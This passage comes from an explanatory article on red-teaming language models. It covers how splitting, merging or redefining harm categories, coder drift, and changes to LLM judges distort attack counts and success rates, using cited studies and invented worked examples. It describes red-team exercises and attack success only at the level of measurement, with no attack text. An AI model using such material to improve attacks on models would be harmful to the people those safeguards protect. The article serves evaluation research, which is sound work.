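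Success also varied with the length of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones and 19.2% with long ones. They succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an attacker can imitate an example, while a definition may make the attacking model more likely to refuse.

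To compare these influences, the team fitted a statistical model that separated the effects of the target, the kind of harm and the source of the instructions. The kind of harm an organiser asked for mattered nearly as much as the model under attack. A typical change of target model shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm shifted them by 1.24. Those factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 21% and 20% respectively.

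The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others. Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, but examples and definitions came with the original five texts, which differed in other ways. The effect of definitions also had the weakest statistical support (p = 0.042). The main patterns recurred when a more advanced commercial model served as attacker or target. However, all the attackers were simulated, and the team does not regard the simulation as a substitute for studying people. A person who reads "make the AI behave badly" can get bored, pursue a pet interest or avoid an upsetting subject, so instructions may affect human attackers differently.

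The study measured success rates, not harm counts. Its counts would have been uninformative because the organisers allotted a third of the 22,500 attacks to each kind of harm. A finding that a third concerned physical harm would only reflect that plan. Counts from any exercise that suggests topics or offers prizes for particular harms also reflect the organisers' choices, though less visibly.

The finding about definitions also matters for codebook revision, because some organisations put harm definitions in the instructions they give attackers. If they revise the definitions in both the instructions and the codebook, attackers may change what they try, and recoding the old attempts would not reveal that change.

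### Three claims a count might support

The easiest claim to support is that the model can produce a given harm. One transcript is enough, provided that someone checks the output. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks seeking personal information, but some of the addresses that the assistant gave appeared to be invented. However large the cluster, the model had leaked personal information only if the details were real. Revising the codebook hardly affects this kind of claim, because a transcript moved from "privacy" to "harassment" still shows what the model did. But a count of zero does not show that the model cannot produce a harm, because the attackers may not have tried to obtain it or the codebook may have had no label for it.

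A team might instead claim that a harm makes up a certain share of the attempts it collected, such as 5% of 800. For this claim, codebook stability and coder agreement matter most. If a new version of the codebook counts 20 more attempts as "self-harm" because they request starvation diets, the share rises from 5% to 7.5% even though the attempts are the same. The attackers' habits don't make the claim false, since it concerns only the collection, but they limit its use because a reader can't tell from the share whether the model is weak on self-harm or the attackers were interested in it.

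The most ambitious claim is about how often a harm occurs in ordinary use. A red-team count can't support this claim, whatever the codebook, because red teamers are trying to cause failures and most users are not. A harm that makes up a third of the count in a red-team contest might appear in one ordinary conversation in a million. To estimate how common the harm is, a developer has to apply the codebook to a representative sample of real conversations. Tracking the rate over time also requires a stable codebook.

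## What splitting, merging, renaming and redefining do to the numbers

A codebook edit makes the counts before and after it incomparable if it moves the border between codes, so that the same attempt belongs under a different code afterwards. The Croatian Bureau of Statistics, in *What is a classification version?*, uses this test to decide when a classification has become a new version. Creating or deleting a category, or moving part of one category into another, makes a new version, but changing a title or an explanatory note does not. The exemption for notes is risky for a red team, because its notes contain the rules for what each code includes. Adding "starvation diets count as self-harm" as a clarification, for example, may move the border of the self-harm code.

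Most revisions combine a few basic edits. The table below assumes that each attempt carries only one code.

| Edit | What the team does | Can a reader reconcile old and new counts from totals alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Divides one code into several | Yes, by adding up the new codes |
| Merge | Combines several codes into one | Only for the combined code, by adding up the old codes |
| Rename | Changes the label but not what it covers | Yes, directly |
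| Redefine | Changes what a code covers | No |
| Add | Creates a code for attempts that coders used to put under other codes | No, unless they all came from one known code |
| Retire | Drops a code and sends its attempts elsewhere | No, unless they all went to one known code |
| Move to another parent | Puts a code under a different heading | Yes, if the team publishes a count for each code |

Moving a code to another parent heading changes only the headings' totals. If a team moves the self-harm code, which has 40 attempts, from "harmful content" to "risks to the user", the first heading's total falls by 40 and the second's rises by 40, but the self-harm count stays the same.

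### Splits and merges

A split is clean if every attempt under the old code receives exactly one of the new codes and no other attempt receives any of them. If a team divides 60 fraud attempts this way into 25 impersonation cases and 35 financial scams, a reader can add the two figures and compare the total with earlier fraud counts.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes a record of how professionals use AI advice in fields such as medicine and lending. Its rule for splitting a category is that each new category records the original as its parent. For example, a lender might start with one category for AI recommendations that appeal to credit risk data, then separate those that cite regulatory guidance from those that cite the lender's own assumptions. Analysts could still count both new categories together under the original. The paper's only demonstration, on 19 medical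 cases, tested the scoring but not this rule.

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that merges the 12 hazards in AILuminate, a public safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, into seven categories. Some hazards had too little public training data for their own category, and others had similar features. Violence was merged with weapons, defamation with hate, and privacy with intellectual property. For comparisons with the benchmark, each category expands back to the hazards it contains, which the paper calls "lossy but consistent". A category always expands to the same hazards, but nobody can tell from 30 cases of "physical harm" how many involved weapons.

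A team that merges codes can compare the merged category with earlier rounds, but it cannot continue the separate series. If it keeps the original codes alongside the merged one, it can publish both series.

Adding detail is safer when the broad headings stay fixed. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) takes this approach for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools. It classifies each risk by where it came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. Developers who adapt the scheme to a new setting can change the narrow categories under these three headings, but not the headings. Results from different settings can then be compared at the level of the headings, though not category by category.

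A split may not be clean even when the totals match. Once "impersonation" is on the list, coders might use it for a fake profile of a former partner, which they would previously have called harassment. If the same number of old fraud attempts moved to other codes, the two new codes would still add up to 60. Matching totals are a useful check, but only comparing individual attempts can confirm that the split was clean.

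### When an attempt carries several codes

Adding the counts also fails when attempts can carry more than one code, as they could in Anthropic's 2022 study. Suppose a team merges two codes, one with 120 attempts and one with 60, and 25 attempts carry both. The sum of 180 includes those 25 attempts twice, so the merged code has 120 + 60 − 25 = 155 attempts.

Without knowing how many attempts carry both codes, a reader can tell only that the merged count lies between 120, if every attempt under the smaller code also carries the larger one, and 180, if none does. Overlap also affects splits. If 8 of the 60 fraud attempts involve both impersonation and a financial scam, the new counts add up to 68. A team that allows several codes per attempt should publish the overlaps or, better, the codes for each attempt.

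Giving the same case both a broad code and a narrow one also distorts counts. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a catalogue of more than 900 kinds of software weakness, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) reports that one organisation, with 1,884 vulnerability records in the data, often tagged a record with both a specific weakness and its broader parent. The ranking counts every tag, so the double tagging inflated the counts for broad categories. MITRE removed the parent tag wherever the organisation had also supplied a more specific one.

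### Edits that require the transcripts

Renaming a category does not by itself change its count, but a new name often comes with a new definition. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition renamed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure". A system prompt is a developer's standing instructions to a model, but the new category covers any material hidden from users that an attacker can read back. A red team that adopted the new name and definition would also count attempts to extract other hidden material, so its count could rise from one year to the next solely because the definition widened.

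When a definition changes, somebody has to apply the new one to the old cases. After psychiatrists published new diagnostic criteria for autism in 2013, staff at the US Autism and Developmental Disabilities Monitoring Network reviewed the 2014 records of four-year-olds at seven sites under both the old and the new definition. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 4 Years* reports a prevalence of 17.0 per 1,000 under the old definition and 14.1 under the new one. The children and their records were the same, so the difference came from the definitions.

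The totals also did not show that children's status changed in both directions. Of the 1,237 children who met at least one definition, 974 met both, 234 met only the old one and 29 met only the new one. The count therefore fell by only 205, from 1,208 to 1,003, although 263 children changed status. The same thing could happen if a red team rewrites its self-harm code to exclude questions about recovery but include starvation diets. The count might hardly change even though many of the attempts it includes are different.

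Adding a code has much the same effect as redefining the codes it draws from. If coders create "emotional dependence" and move some self-harm attempts into it, "self-harm" now covers less, even if nobody edited its definition. Retiring a code broadens whichever codes receive its attempts. Tempest-Walters would have teams record where each retired code's attempts now belong. That is enough if they all go to one code, but if some go to "fraud" and others to "harassment", the team needs to know which attempts went where.

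### A worked example

In the following invented example, a red team collects 400 attempts in each of two rounds and gives each attempt one code. It codes round 1 with version 1 of its codebook, then makes three changes:

- It splits "fraud" into "impersonation" and "financial scams".
- It widens "hate", which takes in 20 attempts from "other".
- It adds "emotional dependence", which takes 10 attempts from "self-harm" and 30 from "other".

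The team codes round 2 with version 2, then goes back and applies version 2 to round 1 as well.

| Category | Round 1, version 1 | Round 1, version 2 | Round 2, version 2 | Apparent change | Revision effect | Change under version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 120 | 140 | 130 | +10 | +20 | −10 |
| Violence | 80 | 80 | 70 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Fraud, total | 60 | 60 | 70 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
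| Fraud: impersonation | no code | 25 | 35 | unknown | unknown | +10 |
| Fraud: financial scams | no code | 35 | 35 | unknown | unknown | 0 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 30 | 30 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Emotional dependence | no code | 40 | 50 | +50 | +40 | +10 |
| Other | 100 | 50 | 50 | −50 | −50 | 0 |
| **All attempts** | **400** | **400** | **400** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

The bottom row counts fraud once, and the changes for emotional dependence treat the missing code in version 1 as zero.

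If the team had published only its original coding of each round, readers would have seen just the first and third columns. Under version 2, hate attempts fell from 140 in round 1 to 130 in round 2, but those two columns would have shown a rise from 120 to 130. Self-harm stayed at 30 under version 2 but would have seemed to fall from 40 to 30. Forty round 1 attempts already fitted the new code for emotional dependence, but the category would have seemed to first appear in round 2.

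The *revision effect* is the change in a count caused by the new codebook alone, measured on the same attempts. Write N₁(v1) for a category's count in round 1 under version 1, and so on. Then:

N₂(v2) − N₁(v1) = [N₂(v2) − N₁(v2)] + [N₁(v2) − N₁(v1)]

The apparent change equals the change on a fixed codebook plus the revision effect. The equation holds because the round 1 count under version 2 is both added and subtracted, so it cancels out. For hate, +10 = −10 + 20, and for self-harm, −10 = 0 − 10. The calculation also works for shares, which a team should use when its rounds differ in size. The share of hate goes from 30% to 32.5% as published, but from 35% to 32.5% under version 2.

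The missing number is usually N₁(v2). Getting it requires recoding the first round, or at least a sample of it. Without it, a reader who knows what the edits did can sometimes work out a range for a count. "Emotional dependence" drew attempts only from "self-harm" and "other", so under version 1 the second round would have had between 30 and 80 self-harm attempts, depending on how many of the 50 dependence attempts met the old definition of self-harm. The first round had 40, which is inside that range, so the reader can't tell whether self-harm rose or fell under version 1.

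The two parts of the equation are also not equally certain. The revision effect of +20 is an exact count for these 400 attempts, provided the coders applied both versions correctly. The fall of 10 compares two separate sets of attempts. If these were random samples from larger pools, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 26 attempts in either direction, and more if a few prolific red teamers supplied most of the attempts. The team can say that it collected fewer hate attempts in round 2, but not that red teamers in general have become less likely to make them.

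The size of the revision effect can also depend on the round. Suppose the team applied version 1 to round 2 and found 115 hate attempts. Under version 1's narrower definition, hate attempts then fell by 5 between rounds, from 120 to 115. Under version 2, they fell by 10, from 140 to 130. The results differ because the attempts that count as hate only under version 2 also fell, from 20 to 15. The revision effect is therefore +20 in round 1 and +15 in round 2. Both falls are correct, but they are based on different definitions of hate, so the team should say which version it used for both rounds.

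### Success rates

A revision can also change an attack success rate without any change in the model's answers. Suppose 12 of the 120 hate attempts in round 1 succeeded, a rate of 10%. If 10 of the 20 attempts that version 2 added to the category also succeeded, the rate rises to 22 of 140, or 15.7%. A reader might think the model had become worse at resisting such attacks, although the transcripts are identical.

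The revision could also hide an improvement. If 13 of the 130 hate attempts in round 2 succeeded, the published rate would be 10% in both rounds. If both rounds were coded under version 2, the rate would fall from 15.7% to 10%.

Sometimes the rate rises in both the category that loses attempts and the category that gains them. Suppose that 60 of the 100 "other" attempts had succeeded, and consider only the 20 that moved to hate:

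| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 12 of 120 (10%) | 22 of 140 (15.7%) |
| Other | 60 of 100 (60%) | 50 of 80 (62.5%) |
| Both together | 72 of 220 (32.7%) | 72 of 220 (32.7%) |

Half of the attempts that moved from "other" to hate had succeeded. That success rate was below the average for "other" and above the average for hate, so the move raised the rate in both categories.

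Medical researchers call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to Rogers that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. *The Will Rogers phenomenon* (1985) compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. The 1977 patients had higher six-month survival in each of the three main stages. But new scans had revealed cancer that had spread without causing symptoms, so doctors put some patients in a worse stage than they would have before. These patients did worse than others in the stage they left and better than others in the stage they joined. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms, which the new scans could not change, survival rates were similar in the two periods.

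In that case, doctors had new information about their patients, but a change in the rules alone can also shift survival rates. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* compared two editions of a standard staging system on the same patients. The newer edition put 11.9% of them in a different stage. Survival rates changed significantly for the two early stages, but not for the two advanced ones. The newer edition also predicted patients' outcomes better. A revised codebook may likewise describe attacks more accurately than the old one and still make the old success rates unsuitable for comparison with new ones.

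*What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (2026), which discusses lung cancer surgery, points out that moving patients between stages can distort survival within each stage but not across the whole group. A red team can likewise use its overall success rate as a check, since moving attempts between codes changes neither the number of attempts nor the number of successes. The check fails if the team judges success by different rules for each code, because an attempt moved from "other" to "hate" might count as a success under one set of rules and a failure under the other.

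### Rankings and the "other" category

Splitting a category can lower its rank even as the harm becomes more common. In the worked example, fraud attempts rose from 60 in round 1 to 70 in round 2. Fraud was the third-largest named category in round 1, behind hate and violence. In round 2 it was split into impersonation and financial scams, which had 35 attempts each and tied for fourth, behind emotional dependence. As a single category, fraud would have tied with violence for second. A reader who compared only the rankings might wrongly conclude that fraud had become less of a concern.

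MITRE's Top 25 list of software weaknesses changed in this way in 2025. In earlier years, the team converted its data to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, replacing any tag outside the set with the nearest broader category in it, or dropping the tag if there was none. In 2025 it used the original tags. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) gives the example of CWE-269, a broad category for mistakes in managing users' privileges, which dropped off the list. It had 219 records of its own, but would have had 633 if the team had still added those from its narrower categories. MITRE thinks the larger number would probably have kept it in the top 25, though the ranking also depends on severity.

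The change may still have been an improvement. MITRE thinks the new figures more accurately reflect how organisations classify vulnerabilities, and narrow categories give developers a better idea of what to fix. But a developer who saw CWE-269 disappear from the list could easily have thought the mistakes it covers had become rarer.

Statistical agencies limit these problems by deciding in advance which categories can be ranked. When the US public health agency, the CDC, ranks causes of death, it leaves out certain group headings and any category whose name begins with "Other" or "All other". If it ranks a subtotal, such as all cancers, it does not also rank the individual cancers. A red team that followed these rules would rank either fraud or its two parts, and would report "other" separately. It would still have to use the same list of categories for each round.

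"Other" still matters even though it is left out of the ranking. In the worked example, it shrank from 25% of attempts to 12.5% entirely because version 2 created named categories for half of its contents. A smaller "other" usually means that the codebook describes the material better, not that red teamers have stopped trying unusual attacks. It also means that some named categories have grown for the same reason. If "other" shrinks sharply between two rounds, readers should suspect a revision and check whether the categories that grew took attempts from it.

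Old "other" attempts are particularly hard to carry over to a new version. HL7 Europe's *v2+ Vocabulary*, a guide to coding health data, warns against mapping "other" codes forward automatically, because a new category may cover cases that used to sit in "other". Nobody can tell from the label which of the 100 "other" attempts belong under hate, which under emotional dependence and which should stay. Mapping "other" back to the older version is easier, because in the example an attempt that fits none of the version 2 codes would not have fitted any of the version 1 codes either. That would not hold if version 2 had also narrowed a named category and moved some of its attempts into "other".

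### Taxonomy drift

Harm counts show only the net result of a revision, so a team may also want to know how many individual attempts changed category. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, defines *taxonomy drift* as the proportion of fixed prompt–response pairs whose category changes under a revision that is supposed to preserve what the categories measure. The pairs must be fixed so that changes in the model's behaviour are not counted as drift. A red team could apply the same idea by recoding the same transcripts and counting how many receive a different harm category.

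In the worked example, 20 attempts moved from "other" to "hate", 30 from "other" to "emotional dependence" and 10 from "self-harm" to "emotional dependence". Together these make up 60 of the 400 attempts, or 15%. The 60 fraud attempts also received new labels. Counting them would double the figure to 30%, although the fraud total can still be compared with earlier rounds. Reynolds's definition does not specify how to treat a clean split like this, so a team reporting drift should say whether its figure includes such splits.

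It should also report drift separately for each category. Drift averages 15%, but half of the "other" attempts moved, along with a quarter of the self-harm attempts and none of the violence attempts. If 20 attempts leave "hate" and 20 others enter, the revision effect on the hate count is zero, but the drift is at least 40 attempts. A reader who only wants to compare totals can ignore this exchange, but it matters to someone studying what hate attacks look like.

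The measure is still only a proposal. Reynolds ran a pilot with 18 test prompts and three models, but had not yet revised the taxonomy in a way that would produce a drift figure.

### Four things that can change

Reynolds's broader argument is that a single result depends on four things, each of which can change or fail separately:

- the *reference*, which is what the model ought to do in a given case
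- the *behaviour* of a particular model in a particular setup
- the *measurement*, which includes the scorer and the scoring rules
- the *taxonomy*, which includes the categories and the procedure for assigning cases to them

Suppose the success rate for insulting jokes falls between two rounds. The developer may have decided that jokes about politicians are acceptable, so getting the model to write one no longer counts as a success. The model may have started refusing more requests. A new scorer may be more lenient, or the team may have moved the most successful attempts to another category. To distinguish these explanations, the team needs a record of its policy on jokes and its scorer as well as the version numbers of the model and the codebook.

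One reference answer in Reynolds's pilot was doubtful. The prompt gave two conflicting instructions to output a colour, then told the model to follow "the previous instruction". Reynolds had decided beforehand that the model should point out the ambiguity. All three models named a colour instead, two answering blue and one green. These responses initially counted as failures, but the disagreement suggested that the expected answer might not be the only reasonable one.

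Reynolds kept the original answer and marked it for review by people who would not see the models' responses. Changing it immediately would have let the responses influence the standard for judging them. The models had passed 12 of 24 pairs of related prompts, or 50%. Excluding the three pairs that depend on the disputed answer would raise the pass rate to 12 of 21, or 57%, without any change in the models' responses.

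The choice of scorer also affected the results, as it did when Wan and colleagues compared evaluators. Reynolds had marked seven responses as violating a policy. One LLM judge found three of them and another found six, though seven cases are too few to rank the judges. A team that switched judges between rounds could mistake such a difference for a change in the model.

A scorer can also fail to apply a revised definition fully. Reynolds cites an experiment by Alloula and colleagues (2026), who gave LLM judges modified definitions of safety. The judges changed an average of 5% of their classifications, although following the definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15%. If a red team widens its definition of "hate" and has an LLM judge recode its old attempts, the measured effect of the revision may be too small. Human coders can also change how they apply a definition, even when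 its wording stays the same.

Reynolds would treat a split category as a new claim that needs its own test, whereas Tempest-Walters emphasises that analysts can continue the old series by adding the parts together. The two positions are compatible because they concern different counts. In the worked example, the team can compare 60 fraud attempts with 70 if the split was clean. To claim that impersonation rose from 25 to 35, the team also needs evidence that coders can reliably distinguish impersonation from a financial scam, which version 1 did not require. Tempest-Walters likewise requires a new reliability check before anyone uses revised categories.

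## When coders change but the written definitions do not

*Coder drift* is a change over time in how coders apply a definition whose wording has not changed. For example, a coder might leave crash diets out of "self-harm" in March but include them by September. A version number identifies only the codebook's wording, so the March and September counts would carry the same one, and a reader would probably attribute the rise to a change in the red-team attempts.

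Drift also undermines the calculation that separates a revision's effect from other changes, because the calculation is valid only if coders applied the new version the same way to both rounds. If they coded the rounds six months apart, the "change under version 2" may include drift.

Replacing the coders can also change harm counts. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful social media posts about US elections, found that crowdworkers' demographics influenced how they applied five content labels, and therefore how often each label appeared. A red team that hires new coders between rounds could get different counts even if no individual coder has changed how they apply the definitions.

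Direct evidence about drift among people who code harm is hard to find. The experiment in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) needed a coder whose accuracy changed over time. The researchers used 24,783 tweets that annotators had classed as hate speech, offensive or neither. But the data did not include any annotator's accuracy over a controlled sequence, so the researchers had to simulate the coder. The most relevant evidence about real people comes from psychology experiments.

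### Rare targets and wider concepts

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, ran seven experiments with Harvard students to test whether people widen a concept when examples of it become rare. In the first, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, shown one at a time, was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end. The mix stayed the same for some students, while for the others the share from the blue end fell in steps to 6%. The students who saw fewer blue dots began to call intermediate dots blue, though they had earlier called such dots not blue.

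The same thing happened with faces. Forty-eight students judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat, and when threatening faces became rare, they called more of the neutral ones threatening.

The last experiment was the most like red-team coding, because participants judged short texts against an abstract standard. Eighty-four students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching instead.

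Warnings did not prevent the shift. In one experiment, Levari and colleagues told students beforehand that blue dots would become less common, and they still widened their idea of blue. In another, with 91 students, the researchers told some to answer the same way if they saw a dot again. They gave others the same instruction and also offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent. Both groups still shifted, but the bonus may have helped. The coefficient that measures the shift was about 30% smaller for students offered the bonus than for those with no special instructions, and about 27% larger for those given only the instruction to be consistent.

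An abrupt fall in blue dots produced much the same shift as a gradual one. When the team made blue dots more common instead, students narrowed their idea of blue.

### Replications and the role of feedback

Other researchers have reproduced the colour result, including in two experiments reported in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. But the shift can reverse when people are told after each answer whether it was right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) analysed 51 people who judged dots online both with and without this feedback. When blue dots became rare, people called more dots blue without feedback, as in the 2018 study, but fewer with it.

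The team suggests that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "no" more often, and may compensate by saying "yes" to doubtful cases. People with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are false alarms, and become more cautious about saying "yes". Psychologists call this caution the low-prevalence effect, and it leads airport baggage screeners to miss more weapons when weapons are rare. The influence of feedback can also last. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who started with feedback did not widen the rare category after the feedback stopped.

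The widening did not clearly appear in a medical task. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) showed images of white blood cells to 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, and reduced the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. The researchers consider the widening weaker and less consistent across studies than the low-prevalence effect, but robust when people have no feedback, do not know how common the target is, and lack a clear standard for judging it.

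Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that some people, particularly older adults, do not show the effect. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite studies in which it appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's. They also describe Levari's later explanation that people judge an item partly by its rank among the items they have seen. When most dots are purple, for example, an intermediate dot is one of the bluest. Levari found in 2022 that the effect shrank or disappeared if the rare category also came to include more extreme examples, which kept the ambiguous items in about the same relative position.

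### What this could mean for red teams

None of these experiments used red-team transcripts, so applying their results to red teaming is an inference. As models get safer, coders see fewer harmful responses and may start to call milder ones harmful, which would hide some of the improvement. In the following invented example, a team tests an old and a new model with 800 attempts each, and each model gives 100 borderline responses.

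| | Old model | New model, same standard | New model, wider standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful responses | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Borderline responses marked harmful | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total marked harmful | 230 | 70 | 100 |
| Attack success rate | 28.8% | 8.8% | 12.5% |

The success rate still drops under the wider standard, but by about 16 percentage points instead of 20. If the new model had produced nearly as many clearly harmful responses as the old one, the wider standard could have made it look worse than the old model when it was slightly better.

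Coders may show such a shift because they often do not find out whether a label was right, and many harm categories have no clear standard for borderline cases. But coders can read a whole transcript and consult written rules, whereas the students saw each dot or face for half a second. If a lead reviewer mostly corrects coders for calling harmless responses harmful, they may instead become too reluctant to label responses harmful, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

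The inference applies more directly to success rates than to counts of what attackers tried. A safer model gives fewer harmful answers about self-harm, but people may try to get them just as often. If attackers lost interest in the subject, coders might begin to apply the "self-harm" code to conversations about ordinary sadness.

### Criteria that change during grading

People may also change their standards because of what they learn from the material. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this *criteria drift*. Their tool, EvalGen, helps developers check a language model's outputs automatically. It suggests criteria, has the user grade some outputs with a thumbs up or down, and selects the automatic checks that best match those grades.

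Nine people from industry with experience building products on language models each tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. By default they worked with 100 tweets, from which GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out well-known names and described each in a sentence. As the participants graded more outputs, they changed the definitions of their criteria and added or dropped some. One who graded before choosing criteria found rules missing from the model's instructions. Another, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. Several wanted to go back and change earlier grades.

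The study is small, and its participants were not coding harm, so it cannot show how often red-team coders do this. But what the participants did closely resembles constant comparison, which is useful while a team is still building its codebook. It becomes a problem when a coder revises a criterion without telling anyone, because the coder then judges later attempts by a rule that is not in the codebook. If the coder writes the rule down and the team issues a new version, the team can measure the effect of the change.

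### Changes to an LLM judge

An LLM judge that grades each attempt in a separate prompt does not see the earlier attempts, so it cannot shift as the students did. It may shift if a team puts many items into one prompt. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), a Llama 3 model was more inclined to label sentences harmful when the prompt contained a larger share of harmful sentences. This is the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found in people.

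A more common risk is that someone changes the judge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses the term "labeler drift" for what happens when a provider updates the labelling model. The models the team tested differed by at least ten percentage points in *recall*, the share of violating items that a judge finds.

Reynolds argues that editing an automated judge's prompt creates a new measuring instrument, unless the evaluators specified beforehand that their claims would cover such edits. The rule for turning a judge's output into a label can also change the results. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared automated safety judges on 35,508 model responses to Chinese-language questions. One of them, Qwen3Guard, can label a response "disputed" instead of safe or unsafe. Counting disputed responses as unsafe raised the share of unsafe responses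 it caught from 45% to 60%, but also the share of safe responses it wrongly flagged from 7% to 15%.

With those error rates, a set of 800 responses containing 100 unsafe ones would produce a count of about 93 under the first rule and 165 under the second, even though the model, the judge and the written definition of "unsafe" would be the same. The first count is close to 100 only because the judge's false alarms nearly offset the unsafe responses it misses.

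### Judges that keep their own definition

A judge can also keep judging the same way after the codebook changes. Alloula, Licini and colleagues tested this in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), which Reynolds cites. They gave a written definition of unsafe requests to 13 models, three of them built to judge safety, and then altered the definition in two ways. One version classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classed any mention of a listed subject as unsafe, so that even asking where to find resources on self-harm would count as unsafe.

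The team tested the judges on 779 examples in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and the judges made only about a third of the changes that the new definitions required. In the worked example, where a wider definition of "hate" took in 20 more attempts, a judge that made a third of those changes would produce a revision effect of about 7.

Alloula and colleagues attribute the failure to a notion of safety the judges acquired in training. The judges were about as accurate with no definition as with the original one, which suggests they had not been relying on it. When the team replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges made more than twice as many changes, but still too few. Most could also follow an absurd definition under which only ball sports were unsafe. But some, including the Claude models, got 15% to 45% of cases wrong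 when the requests were harmful by ordinary standards but unrelated to sport.

In the experiment, judges gave a verdict of safe or unsafe, not a harm category. A judge may follow a new boundary between "fraud" and "impersonation" more readily, because neither label implies that the request is acceptable. Neutral names for codes are easy to try, but a team should test them on its own attempts, choosing ones whose correct label differs between the old and new versions. A judge's agreement with people under the old definition is weak evidence that it will follow a new one, since Alloula and colleagues found no consistent link between a judge's accuracy and how readily it changes.

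Overall agreement can also be misleading when most responses have the same label. In the pilot with 18 test prompts, Reynolds had an LLM judge grade all 54 responses and showed it the expected behaviour for each prompt. The judge agreed with Reynolds on 67% to 98% of responses, depending on the type of label. But most responses had the same label, and the judge did not correctly label any of those Reynolds had marked as a safety risk. Giving every response the most common safety-risk label would have produced higher agreement.

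Reynolds then tried three judge models, each with two amounts of information. None of the six combinations identified more than two of the 11 responses that Reynolds considered partial successes. The reference labels are one person's provisional judgements, but the result suggests that red teams should test LLM judges on each category separately, as they should test people.

### Checking for drift

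The most direct check is a *hidden control set*, a fixed set of already coded attempts that the team mixes into each round without telling coders which ones they are. If the definitions have not changed, any consistent difference between the old and new labels comes from the coders. The team can use the same set to check an LLM judge.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used a similar check in a study of annoying writing habits in research papers. Two annotators each labelled 80 items twice without being told which were repeats. The first gave 61 items the same label both times, and the second gave 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, so there was no sign of drift in either direction.

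A control set can miss a change in how an annotator uses a rare category. The second annotator labelled 5.6% of one group of items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day. Among the repeats, however, only two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which could easily be chance. Eighty repeats contain few examples of a category that covers 5% to 10% of the material, so a red team should deliberately include more attempts from its rare categories in the control set.

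The control set also needs borderline attempts, because those are the ones people reclassified in Levari's experiments. If it contains only obvious cases, coders could widen a category considerably and still give every control attempt its old label. A few extreme cases may also be useful, since Levari's later result suggests they could help keep coders' standards steady, but nobody should assume this works for red-team transcripts without testing it.

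The number of changes in each direction also matters. If 10 of 100 control attempts move into "hate" and 2 move out, an imbalance this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If 4 move in and 1 moves out, chance could easily explain the difference, and the team would need a larger control set to tell whether the coding had shifted.

A control set cannot show that the original labels were right, since coders may repeat an old mistake. It also cannot show how coders treat a kind of attack that did not exist when the team assembled the set. Coders may recognise attempts they have seen repeatedly, or notice that the transcripts mention an old model, so the team should remove such clues and keep some control attempts in reserve.

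A second check is to have two coders label the same sample each month and track their agreement. This can show that one coder has drifted away from the other, or that a new coder reads a definition differently, but not that both have drifted in the same way. Levari's results suggest that they would drift together if both see the same fall in harmful responses. A falling kappa also doesn't prove that anyone has drifted, because harmful responses may just have become rarer. Suppose two coders disagree on 16 of 800 attempts in each of two rounds. Kappa is about 0.95 if each marks 200 attempts as harmful, but about 0.59 if each marks only 20.

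A team using an LLM judge can *pin* its version, which means specifying an exact release of the model instead of whichever one the provider currently offers. The team should also save the prompt, the settings and the rule for converting outputs into labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* reports pinning versions where possible and checking every model update against examples with trusted labels. A red team can run the same check with its control set before using a new judge to produce counts.

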